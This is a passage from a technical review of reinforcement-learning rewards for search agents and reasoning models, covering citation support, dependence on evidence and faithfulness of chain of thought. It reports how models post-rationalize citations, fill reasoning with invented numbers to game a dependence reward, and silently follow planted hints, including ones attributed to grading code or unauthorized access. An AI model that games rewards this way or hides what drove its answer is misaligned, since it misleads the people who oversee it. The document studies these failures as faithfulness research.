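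This comparison doesn't show whether a citation reward helps from the start of training, since both runs had already trained with it for 650 steps. It also mostly measures report quality, because only one of the four benchmarks gives citations much weight, in two of its four scoring components. The two runs scored 86.4 and 86.7 on that benchmark, so the model evidently kept citing well for another 650 steps without the reward.

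In the main training run, the citation reward stayed off for much longer, citation quality fell, and the researchers switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until the end at step 4,000. Citation precision rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 90.5 in the finished agent, and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. All the rewards acted together over that period, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the citation reward.

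The null result in DR Tulu is therefore compatible with the gains elsewhere. CaRR and Kim et al. both measured correct answers, and both added a reward for work that helps to find them. CaRR rewarded finding every link in the chain behind a hard search question, while the PRM in Kim et al. mostly judged searches. In DR Tulu, the rubrics already rewarded the report's content, so the citation reward was left to improve the citations, and there is no obvious reason why better citations would make a report more complete or correct. A developer who wants supported citations has some reason to use such a reward, at least now and then during training. The evidence that rewarding support alone improves answers is much weaker, and comes mainly from the gain of about 1.5 points with VERITAS.

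### When the judge is wrong

All these rewards depend on verifiers that can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked CaRR's judge by hand on ten answers and found it right on 95.1% of 164 facts. At that rate, if errors are independent, a question with ten facts has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict. An isolated error changes the final reward by only about 0.03, but the connectivity check can increase the effect. If the judge wrongly rejects the fact that joins the parkway to the highway, the agent also loses credit for the depot and the city, even if it documented them well.

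For VERITAS, one of the researchers labeled 100 examples, and the small judge's labels matched 91 of them. Those examples came from Search-R1, before any policy had trained against the judge. The judge may be less accurate on reasoning from a policy trained over thousands of attempts to produce what the judge accepts. Its 9% error rate on the labeled examples is also not much smaller than the 12-point improvement it measured.

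Using a weaker judge may matter less than expected. Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, in place of the GPT models that wrote the rubrics and judged the reports. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and to 59.6 with the GPT models. On the benchmark that counts citations, the scores were 85.3 and 85.8. The swap changed the rubrics and the citation judge together, so the weaker citation judge alone may have had an even smaller effect, or a gain elsewhere may have hidden a loss from it.

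But some errors are systematic, and averaging over many claims won't remove them. Abbas and colleagues found that standard entailment models did no better than chance at flagging numbers recalled from memory that contradicted the altered passages. A reward built on such a model would be the same for 1932 and 1936 as long as the rest of the sentence matched.

### Filtering claims instead of training on them

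A developer can also apply the support check to each finished answer instead of using it to train the policy, as VeriCite does. The policy writes a draft, the verifier tests each claim against its source, and the system removes or rewrites claims that fail before the reader sees them. Because the verdicts are not used as a reward, the policy cannot learn to exploit the verifier's errors. The verifier is also easy to replace when a better one appears.

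The disadvantage of a filter is that it has to check every answer for as long as the system is in use. It also can't make the policy search for missing evidence. It can delete the unsupported guess about Kingston, but a reward like CaRR's gives the agent a reason to find the city. A filter will also wrongly delete some supported claims and keep some unsupported ones. DR Tulu's reports contain about 36 citations on average, and a verifier as accurate as CaRR's would misjudge nearly two of them per report. Since most claims in a good report have support, most of these errors would be deletions of sound claims.

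Reports can also be filtered before training. Shao and colleagues had an early version of DR Tulu write new reports, kept only those that scored above 0.6 for both rubric coverage and citation precision, and trained the agent to imitate them. The agent improved slightly at first. After reinforcement learning, though, it scored lower on two of the benchmarks than an agent that had skipped this stage, so they left the stage out of the final system.

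### What a support reward cannot distinguish

Under every reward described here, a post-rationalized citation earns full credit whenever the source supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the agent visibly settled on its answer before it chose a source. The question asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent trained on outcomes had not identified the spy. In its notes, it considered several intelligence officials, settled on "American" because of the difficulty, and then picked a page to cite. Its response said that the novelist David Ignatius is an American journalist and cited an encyclopedia article that fully supports this claim. The response earned nothing because the journalist in the question was Australian. If the journalist had been American, an outcome reward would have given full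 credit, and even CaRR would have given at least 0.7.

The agent trained with CaRR found the right spy and the right journalist, and cited a source for each part of its answer. But its notes show it fitting evidence to an answer it already held. The question describes a spy who gave himself away to a group of foreign officers, while the article the agent found says an old acquaintance recognized him. The agent noticed the difference and decided to cite the article anyway. The sentence it wrote agrees with the article, so it would pass a check against its source.

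An agent can reasonably guess an answer first and then look for evidence, since people test hypotheses this way. But checking that the cited evidence supports the claim can't show whether the agent would have abandoned its answer if the evidence had contradicted it.

The judge's scores can also vary independently of how much a model relies on the retrieved documents, as they did in the VERITAS experiments. One version of Search-R1 was also rewarded for using the right output format. It tended to go straight from the retrieved documents to its next query without writing anything about them, so its reasoning passed the judge only 36.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary version. Yet its accuracy was 43.6%, slightly higher than the ordinary version's 43.1%. A comparable model trained without a search engine reached only 27.6%, so the version with the format reward must have relied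 on the documents a good deal, even though it hardly mentioned them. Rewarding a policy for writing about documents may therefore change what it writes more than how much it uses them.

None of these four experiments altered a passage and reran the trained policy to see whether its claims changed. VERITAS would be a convenient place to start because it uses the same base model and training framework as Search-R1, which Khan and Bhuyan have already tested by planting passages. Running their test on both would show whether rewarding support also makes citations harder to move. Replacing a number in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the reward had made the policy rely on them.

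## Training experiments that alter the evidence and reward dependence on it

Several groups have trained models with rewards computed by removing, hiding or changing part of the evidence and measuring the effect on a model's output. These experiments are the closest existing tests of a reliance check as a step reward. They differ in what the reward can change (the citation, the step or the final answer) and in whether they measure the effect on the model being trained or on another model.

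### Choosing citations by removing the cited text

*SelfCite* scores a citation by adding its necessity and sufficiency, which leaves

*reward = log p(statement | only the cited sentences) − log p(statement | all sentences except the cited ones)*

Chuang and colleagues first used this score to select citations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained to cite sentences from long documents, wrote an answer. For each statement, a program sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest score. They then trained the model on 2,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the selected citations over one with the same statements and the original citations.

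On five sets of questions, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. Answer accuracy hardly changed after training, from 69.6 to 69.8. GPT-4o judged the citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statement and were all relevant, so the gains show better support but do not establish whether the trained model's citations also match what it relied on.

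The method also doesn't discourage post-rationalization, because it compares citations for a statement that is already fixed. In the earlier invented example, the Sydney Harbour Bridge sentence has a probability of 0.98 with passage 2 and 0.95 without it. Citing passage 2 then gets a reward of about 0.03, and citing the passage about ferries gets about −0.03. The reward correctly favors passage 2, but the model could have written the sentence from memory, and the reward doesn't penalize that.

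Citing more text is an easy way to raise this reward. Each extra cited sentence leaves less evidence behind when the program removes the citation, and more when it removes everything else. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and training a model on them directly increased its average citation length from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens across all five sets of questions. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both answers in each pair cited the same number of sentences. F1 on HotpotQA then rose to 71.5, with citations averaging 105.7 tokens. Even with this fix, training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 raised the average to 195.2 tokens and lowered F1 to 64.4.

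### Rewarding each search turn for using its results

A reward for reliance has to be able to change what the policy writes, as well as what it cites. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, come closest to this with a method called CIPO. Their agent works in turns. In each turn it writes a thought and a search query, then receives passages. CIPO takes the thought and query of the next turn and computes how likely the policy was to write them with and without access to those passages:

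*reward = [log p(next turn | passages visible) − log p(next turn | passages hidden)] / number of tokens in the next turn*

The program hides the passages by stopping the next turn's tokens from attending to them, while leaving their text in place. The method needs no new text from the policy, no human labels and no separate reward model. The final turn gets an ordinary outcome reward.

Guo and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on seven question sets. They also measured how often the agent used evidence that supported the answer and how often it used irrelevant evidence. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent. F1 measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

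| Reward | Use of supporting evidence (%) | Use of irrelevant evidence (%) | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9 | 11.3 | 0.372 |
| Dependence on passages only | 48.5 | 28.9 | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 0.504 |

Rewarding dependence alone more than doubled the use of both kinds of evidence. This makes sense because a thought that relies on a misleading passage also becomes less likely when the passage is hidden. Adding the outcome reward reduced the use of irrelevant evidence to 9.1%. A 3-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern, with irrelevant evidence use at 31.7% under the dependence reward alone and 10.6% under both rewards. A dependence reward therefore seems to need an outcome reward too, at least when some search results are bad.

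The first row makes dependence alone look better than it was. Its F1 is the same as the score the paper reports elsewhere for Search-R1. In the same comparison of training algorithms, plain GRPO scored 0.429, almost the same as dependence alone. The combined reward still beat plain GRPO by 7.5 points, and it beat IGPO, the best competing method with step rewards, by 4.7. IGPO rewards a turn for making the correct answer more likely.

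Guo and colleagues also used a language model to help classify where the support for each answer came from. Among correct answers, 70.2% drew their support from the search results with CIPO, compared with 59.4% with IGPO. About three in ten correct answers still did not draw their support from the search results after training with CIPO, which rewards dependence on the evidence.

It is less clear which behaviour CIPO rewards. In the printed equations, the score for how much turn 3 depends on the results of turn 2 goes to turn 2 and the turns before it. Turn 3 gets credit only for its own search and what comes later. If the code does the same, the reward mainly trains the agent to make searches that will change its next move, and only indirectly to use what it found. This may be a notation error, but which turn gets the credit would matter to anyone who wanted to reward the step that cites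 the evidence.

The score also has the usual weaknesses of removing evidence. It can miss reliance on a fact that an earlier search also returned, it has no control edit, and it favours thoughts that quote the passages at length.

### Rewarding use of an image

CIPO's score (before the division by length), averaged over everything the policy might write, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the passages, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, put a divergence of this kind directly into the training objective of models that reason about images. They had found that 67% of 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO came from misreading the image.

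Their method, PAPO, hides a random 60% of the image in small patches and maximizes

*GRPO objective + γ × KL(output with full image, output with masked image) − η₁ × entropy with full image − η₂ × entropy with masked image*

Entropy measures how random the output is, and γ, η₁ and η₂ are weights. The KL term rewards dependence on the image. It applies equally to every token of the response, including those that don't describe the image.

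With GRPO, average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4–17.5% across models and algorithms, but the 17.5% comes from a comparison with a baseline whose training had collapsed. Gains were larger on questions that can't be answered without the image, as expected if the method works as intended. For the 7-billion-parameter model, though, three quarters of the gain on those questions came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The number of errors from misreading the image fell by 30.5%.

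The results depended heavily on γ. The table shows average accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| γ | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 47.9 |
| 0.005 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 49.9 |
| 0.04 | 34.4 |

Doubling the best weight made the model collapse. Larger models collapsed more easily, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so at a weight of 0.02 unless the entropy terms were included. Hiding the whole image instead of part of it also made models collapse sooner. A collapsed model inserted words unrelated to the question into its reasoning.

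The way the KL term is estimated helps explain this. If *r* is the probability of the response with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one, the estimate is *r* − log *r* − 1. This is 0.31 when *r* is 2 and 6.70 when *r* is 10, with no upper limit. The estimate doesn't account for whether the difference in probability makes sense, and it is also positive when *r* is below 1, so a response that becomes more likely without the image still adds to the total.

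Training can also increase the difference in two ways. The policy could make better use of the full image, or it could just become worse at predicting its own response from the masked one. CIPO limits the second effect by computing each score before the update and holding it fixed, but the policy could still become worse at this prediction over many updates.

Entropy rose for both the full and the masked image as training collapsed, so Wang and colleagues tried penalizing it. Penalizing it only for the masked image delayed the collapse, while penalizing it only for the full image prevented the collapse and gave 61.1%. Penalizing both gave 61.7%. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also prevented the collapse and gave 60.4%. At a γ of 0.04, none of these penalties prevented collapse, including the two entropy penalties together.

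### Rewarding the right response to altered evidence

PAPO and CIPO reward any difference, so they reward bad responses to missing evidence as well as good ones. *DeFacto* (2025), another method for questions about images, specifies what the response should be. It masks the relevant region in some training images and rewards the policy for answering "Unknown" on those. It penalizes any definite answer on the masked images, and penalizes the correct answer most, because the policy could not have seen the evidence for it. On the other images, it rewards the correct answer and gives a further reward for selecting the relevant region.

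When the evidence has been removed, penalizing correct answers more than wrong ones is reasonable for a question about a particular photograph, because a correct answer is then either a lucky guess or a sign of a shortcut. It works badly for facts the model may have already learned. If a program deletes the year from passage 2 and the model still answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, the same rule would penalize it more than if it had answered 1950. This would train the model to say it can't answer questions that it can. A developer could avoid this by asking what year the passages give and rewarding the answer that they don't give one.

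Han and colleagues also change the available evidence, but their aim is to help a model correct its mistakes. One of their three kinds of edit, "Observe", changes which observations are available or when they arrive. In a clinical example, the edit removes a heart scan but keeps the patient's oxygen readings, or makes the scan arrive later. One model, the Proposer, writes the edit and explains what it would mean for the diagnosis. Another, the Solver, reads this before looking at the original case again.

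Only the Proposer learns from the reward. It is rewarded when the Solver corrects a wrong answer or keeps a right one, and penalized when the Solver changes a right answer to a wrong one or stays wrong. Smaller bonuses, such as one for making the true answer more probable, can't offset the penalty for a wrong revised answer. On a set of diagnosis questions with edits only to observed evidence, increasing the training set from 400 to 533 examples left the number of corrected answers at 36 but eliminated changes from right answers to wrong ones.

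The Solver's weights never change, so the experiment can't show whether training makes a model rely more on evidence.

### Measuring what evidence is worth to another model

A program can also remove evidence and watch how a separate, fixed model responds. In Gao and Marttinen (2026), *MAVEN*, the policy reads a long document and keeps a list of evidence. It can add an item, drop one, or link two and explain how they fit together. A frozen 4-billion-parameter verifier then reads only the question and the list, and a program measures how well it predicts the correct answer:

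*value of list = (prediction loss with no evidence − prediction loss with the list) / prediction loss with no evidence*

At the end, each remaining item gets credit for how much the list's value would fall without it. An item also gets credit for any improvement when the policy first added it, which helps with duplicates. If the leaflet and the newspaper both give the footbridge's opening year, neither gets credit at the end, but whichever the policy added first keeps its earlier credit.

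Evidence can also be useful only in combination. For this, the reward for linking items *i* and *j* is

*synergy = V(all) − V(all but i) − V(all but j) + V(all but both)*

where *V* is the value of the list, and a negative result counts as zero. Take a question about which of two obscure bridges is older. Suppose the list is worth 0.6 with both opening years and nothing with only one. The synergy is then 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6. For the leaflet and the newspaper, where either is enough, it is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, so linking them earns nothing. Of all these trials, MAVEN deals most directly with overdetermination.

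On a benchmark of long documents, MAVEN raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.0 points over the best alternative for each of three models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. One alternative rewarded models for listing the evidence that the dataset marks as relevant. With the 14-billion-parameter model, MAVEN also kept fewer misleading passages.

But MAVEN's reward measures how useful the evidence is to the verifier. The policy still has access to the whole document when it answers, and it could also answer from memory and produce a convincing list of evidence. MAVEN is therefore closer to an unusually good check of whether the evidence supports the answer than to a test of whether the policy relied on it.

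The video experiments of Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy included a similar reward, but it removed reasoning steps and left the video intact. Their necessity term took one step out of the chain, together with any steps that depended on it. A frozen copy of the model then looked at 8 of the 16 video frames that the policy had seen, read what remained of the chain, and assigned a probability to the correct answer. A step counted as necessary if this probability fell by more than 0.1 and as unnecessary if it fell by 0.02 or less:

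*necessity reward = share of necessary steps − 0.5 × share of unnecessary steps*

They combined this with a reward for placing boxes correctly and another for steps that matched a reference chain in content and order. The table compares the result with GRPO using only outcome and format rewards. Box overlap, from 0 to 1, measures how well the cited boxes match the named objects.

| Training | Runs | Accuracy (%) | Box overlap |
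|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and format only | 3 | 87.0 | 0.660 |
| All three process rewards added | 2 | 86.7 | 0.667 |
| Process rewards without necessity | 1 | 86.6 | 0.637 |
| Process rewards credited to single steps, weight 0.3 | 1 | 86.7 | 0.658 |
| Process rewards credited to single steps, weight 1.0 | 1 | 84.2 | 0.607 |

The process rewards had no clear effect, and they did not make the answers depend more on the video. When the researchers removed the decisive object from every frame, answers flipped more often than in the control, by 49 points with the process rewards and 50 without. With so few runs of 1,000 training steps each, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. One possible reason for the null result is that the frozen model still saw half of the frames, so it may often not have needed any particular step of the chain.

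The experiment also shows that a single run can mislead. In the first pair of runs, the process rewards appeared to improve box overlap by 0.017, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.021. But two runs of plain GRPO, identical except for the random seed, differed by 0.015. The main results for CIPO, PAPO and MAVEN do not include a comparable estimate of variation between runs. Their gains are mostly larger and appear in several models, but an improvement of a point or two on any one benchmark is weak evidence.

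### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

A learned reward model can't detect from the text alone whether a source influenced that text, but a program can test this and give the reward model the result. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) did this with information the policy was not supposed to use. In one setting, "Math Book", the prompt included the worked solution to the problem and an instruction not to consult it. In the other, "BiasQA", the policy chose "his" or "her" to fill a blank in a sentence that named someone's profession, and the prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

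For each response, their method works as follows:

1. A program removes the cue. It replaces the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".
2. The policy answers again.
3. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence to the original response admitting that it used the forbidden information.
4. The reward model scores the response with this admission included.

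A stricter version adds the admission only if the original answer matches the cue and the new one doesn't. It is less likely to be triggered by random variation between two answers, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, had the reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the best. They counted an explanation as misleading if it did not mention the cue and the answer matched the cue only when the cue was present. The table shows the percentage of misleading explanations with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, using the majority answer from 16 samples.

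| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Admission if the answer changed | 35.2 | 7.5 |
| Admission only if the answer also matched the cue | 32.5 | 11.7 |

Training with the ordinary reward model made the explanations more misleading. The model gave higher scores to correct answers but lower scores to responses that admitted using the solution, so responses scored best when they used the solution without saying so. The admissions more than reversed this effect for BiasQA but made almost no difference for Math Book, where the changes were within the variation between three runs. Misleading explanations were less common with the admissions in 14 of 16 comparisons across both settings, two reward models and two ways of sampling answers.

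The evaluation somewhat favours the method because the same cue-removal test provided both the training signal and the final score. The result is still better evidence than a judge's opinion of the text, since the program reran the trained policy without the cue.

Ferreira and colleagues wanted the policy to stop using a source or admit using it, while a citation reward is meant to make the policy use the source it names. The same design could work for both goals. A program could change the year in passage 2, run the policy again, and add a note to the cited step recording whether the year in the answer changed. A reward model would probably need training to interpret such notes, because an admission of breaking a rule is much easier to judge than a report that a date stayed the same.

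### Single steps and whole answers

These trials reward different things, and only some of them reward single steps.

| Trial | What the program alters | Whose response it measures | What gets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Cited sentences | The policy's | Each citation |
| Guo and colleagues | Latest search results | The policy's | Each turn |
| Gao and Marttinen | Items on the evidence list | A frozen verifier's | Each change or link |
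| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy | Reasoning steps | A frozen verifier's | The whole chain, or each step |
| Wang and colleagues | Most of the image | The policy's | The whole response |
| *DeFacto* | The relevant part of the image | The policy's | The answer and selected regions |
| Ferreira and colleagues | A forbidden cue | The policy's | The whole response |
| Han and colleagues | Hypothetical evidence | A frozen Solver's | The proposed edit |

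Of these experiments, only CIPO measures how the policy's own reasoning depends on retrieved text and then rewards individual turns. It uses a formula instead of the learned model a PRM would use, so it doesn't measure whether a turn is correct or well supported. A turn can also contain several claims, and CIPO doesn't link any of them to a particular citation.

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to combine a learned PRM with removing the evidence that an individual step cites. Chi and Wang trained a PRM on altered steps, but their setup had no retrieved evidence to remove. Gui and colleagues trained theirs on edited images, but the steps it scored had been written beforehand, so the scores measure whether the image supports a step, not whether it drove the step.

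An ordinary PRM could be trained on labels that record whether each step still appears when its source is removed. It could learn that steps about famous bridges often come from memory and steps about village footbridges rarely do, but it couldn't tell a sentence copied from passage 2 from an identical one recalled from memory. To do that, a step reward needs the result of a fresh alteration of the evidence each time. This result can be an input to the PRM, as in the design of Ferreira and colleagues, or a separate term beside the PRM's score, as CIPO does with its outcome reward.

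## Training experiments that alter the reasoning and reward dependence on it

Related experiments alter the chain of thought instead of the sources. A program cuts, corrupts or reorders the reasoning and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Training rewards the model for a large drop because it suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. Most of these experiments use puzzles and mathematics, where the question contains everything the model needs. They test whether the answer depended on a step, but checking a citation requires testing whether the step depended on the cited source.

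### Two measures of reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether outcome rewards teach models to rely on the reasoning they write. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. It then compares the probability of the original answer at each cut with its probability after the full reasoning:

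*CIR = average over all cuts of JS(probability at the cut, probability after full reasoning)*

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and has a maximum of about 0.69. Suppose a model assigns the answer 68 a probability of 0.90 before any reasoning on the Sydney bridge question and 0.95 after it. The divergence at that first cut is 0.005. For a long multiplication, where the probability might rise from 0.02 to 0.95, it is 0.54.

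Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini derives an answer from the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Outcome training of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles, lowered CIR on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its prompt.

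These models gained little from the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better, while on the other tasks it did 18 points worse. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics problem set, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model's answers depend on its reasoning, but mainly when the task can't be learned without it.

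In separate runs, Yu and colleagues added either CIR, computed at ten cuts, or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy on the trained tasks stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. The reasoning also contained more concrete steps and calculations, although these could be worthless. One model trained with CIR had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with apparently invented three-digit numbers and answered 557. CIR can reward invented numbers when the answer depends on them, because cutting them changes the answer.

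Training on examples of good reasoning also raised CIR. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the model first learned to imitate 64 examples per training set from a stronger model, o3-mini. After outcome training, its CIR was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples.

### Scrambling the order of the steps

Cutting reasoning removes information, and corrupting it adds false information. The answer may change for either reason, even if the model made little use of the reasoning as an argument. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, try to avoid this by keeping every step and changing only the order. CRoS is short for "causality reward on scrambled CoTs", and it works as follows:

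1. A program treats each non-empty line of the reasoning as a step. It skips reasoning with fewer than four steps.
2. It draws a random order and computes Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order, minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs.
3. It accepts the first order with a τ of 0.3 or less. If 200 draws all fail, it takes the one with the lowest τ.
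4. It makes two scrambled versions in this way, and a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the original answer after each version.

If four steps come out in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, three of the six pairs keep their order and three are reversed. τ is 0, so the program accepts this order. The score is

*score = log p(answer | question, original steps) − average log p(answer | question, scrambled steps)*

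where each log-probability is an average over the tokens of the answer. If it is −0.1 after the original steps and −0.7 and −0.9 after the two scrambled versions, the score is 0.7.

CRoS doesn't use this score directly as a reward. It ranks the correct answers in each GRPO group by score, from lowest to highest, and gives each one

*bonus = 0.3 × [2 × (rank − 1) / (number of correct answers − 1) − 1]*

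When five answers are correct, they get bonuses of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 on top of the outcome reward of 1. Wrong answers and lone correct answers get no bonus. Even the lowest-ranked correct answer scores higher than a wrong one in the same format.

Ranking matters because log-probabilities vary a lot between questions. When the researchers set the weight to 1 and used raw scores, average accuracy on unseen tasks was 34.5%, compared with 39.8% with ranking. But ranking also magnifies tiny differences. If all eight answers in a group are correct and their scores are nearly equal, the bonuses still run from −0.3 to 0.3, and little else distinguishes the answers' rewards in GRPO.

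### Whose reading the score measures

The frozen copy makes the score harder to interpret, because the score measures how much the order of the steps matters to the model as it was before training. The trained policy could compute the answer before writing anything and still write orderly reasoning that helps the frozen copy reach the same answer. MAVEN has the same limitation because it scored lists of evidence by their value to a frozen verifier.

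A policy trained with PAPO could raise its reward by getting worse at predicting its response from the masked image. This wouldn't raise the reward under CRoS, because the scorer is frozen and the policy's predictions are not part of the score.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 12,000 puzzles, some about relationships between siblings, friends and colleagues and the others about missing numbers in a grid. They then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle. It solved 46.8% after training with CRoS, 41.8% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 37.0% before training.

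This test had only 100 problems of each kind. With 500 of each, the scores were 44.9% and 43.6%, which cut the gain from 5.0 points to 1.3. In other comparisons, CRoS led by 5.8 points when training used only the number grids, 0.2 when training used five kinds of game, and 2.0 with a 12-billion-parameter model. On new puzzles of the two trained kinds, CRoS and the outcome reward tied at 34.5%. CRoS probably helps a little on unfamiliar tasks, but 5 points is too high an estimate.

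### What the rival rewards taught

The same experiment tested rewards based on earlier ways of altering the reasoning. Early Answering cuts the reasoning at five points and rewards the policy when the answer changes. Adding Mistakes writes an error into a step, has the policy continue from there, and rewards a changed answer. The table compares them with CIR and CRoS. Each reward was added to the outcome reward only when the answer was correct.

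| Added reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks, 100 problems each (%) | Accuracy, 500 problems each (%) | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 43.6 | 1,890 |
| Early Answering | 34.2 | 34.3 | 350 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 35.4 | 316 |
| Adding Mistakes | 43.0 | 41.9 | 754 |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 44.9 | 1,762 |

Both rewards based on cutting made the reasoning much shorter and less useful. A language model judged 31% of the steps informative under CIR and 41% under Early Answering, compared with 52% under the outcome reward alone. Under these two rewards, only about 30% of the reasoning traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. According to the researchers, a policy that includes little useful information has to guess more, and a guess is likely to change wherever the program cuts the reasoning. This instability raises the reward because it is measured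 as dependence on the reasoning.

With the Adding Mistakes reward, by contrast, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell to 31%, from 80% under the outcome reward, on a game where the player combines numbers to reach a target. Across the five unseen tasks, the share of reasoning with a phrase such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. A policy that notices a planted error and corrects it keeps its original answer and so loses this reward, even though noticing errors is one of the main benefits of writing out the reasoning.

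Yu, Chen and colleagues also argue that CRoS is less sensitive to changes of content. They varied where in the reasoning they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for Early Answering, from 0.36 to 0.54 for Adding Mistakes and from 0.07 to 0.12 for CRoS. But CRoS is on a different scale. Its highest score was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for Adding Mistakes, so this test doesn't show that CRoS is the less sensitive of the two.

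Rewarding dependence on the reasoning lowers accuracy more when correct answers aren't also rewarded. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced single steps with irrelevant facts, had the model continue, and trained it on the continuations that made its original answer less likely. Qwen3-8B scored 87% on grade-school mathematics when this training also included the correct answers. Without them it scored 39%, although its measured dependence on its reasoning was more than twice as high. CIPO, which rewarded dependence on search results, needed an outcome reward for a similar reason.

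*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning leads other models to the same answer. Combining this reward with one for correctness often made the model worse at both, so the researchers trained for correctness separately, by imitation.

### Why CIR did well in one study and badly in the other

CIR did not reduce accuracy in the experiments of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, but it lowered it by 7.6 points in the CRoS comparison. Much of this difference comes from what each study tested. The first measured accuracy on the tasks used in training. The CRoS comparison found only a small loss, from 34.5% to 32.5%, on new puzzles of the two kinds used in training, and the large loss on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

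Even that loss depended on the training data. When training used only the number grids, CIR scored 43.4% on the unseen tasks and the outcome reward scored 39.2%. When training used five kinds of game, CIR scored 39.2% and the outcome reward scored 40.8%. Because the results vary this much, neither study shows whether CIR is generally harmful.

The length of the reasoning before the reward takes effect may also matter. In the first study, outcome training often left only a sentence or two of reasoning, and longer reasoning tended to have a higher CIR. A policy that writes so little has little to cut, so it is more likely to raise its score by adding steps. Gemma wrote 1,331 tokens on average before training, so it could cut much more.

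The weight of the reward does not explain CIR's lower score. When Yu, Chen and colleagues gave CIR the same ranking and weight as CRoS, it still averaged 34.1% over five levels of difficulty, compared with 38.0% for the outcome reward. Rewarding SR along with CIR brought the reasoning back to 1,376 tokens, but accuracy on the unseen tasks rose only to 38.2%.

### Admitting to hints and following them

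The clearest benefit of CRoS was that the model's reasoning more often acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The researchers took questions the model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer as a hint, attributing it to the user, the grading code, the question's metadata or unauthorized access. Among the cases where the model switched to the wrong answer, a language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 34.0% with CRoS, compared with 18.8% with the outcome reward alone and 10.7% with CIR. Under a stricter rule that required the reasoning to name the source of the hint, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward.

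One question was to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin tosses. The correct answer is 0.234375, but the metadata gave 0.24609375. The model trained with Adding Mistakes wrote out the right multiplication but gave the metadata's number as the result. The CRoS model calculated 0.234375, wrote that the metadata suggested a different answer, and then gave the metadata's answer.

CRoS also made the model follow hints more often. The rate was 21.8%, the highest of all the rewards, compared with 13.9% for the outcome reward. Multiplying each rate by the share of cases in which the model didn't acknowledge the hint gives a rough estimate of silent hint-following, about 11% of questions for the outcome reward and 14% for CRoS. If this estimate is right, CRoS considerably increased open hint-following but did not reduce silent hint-following.

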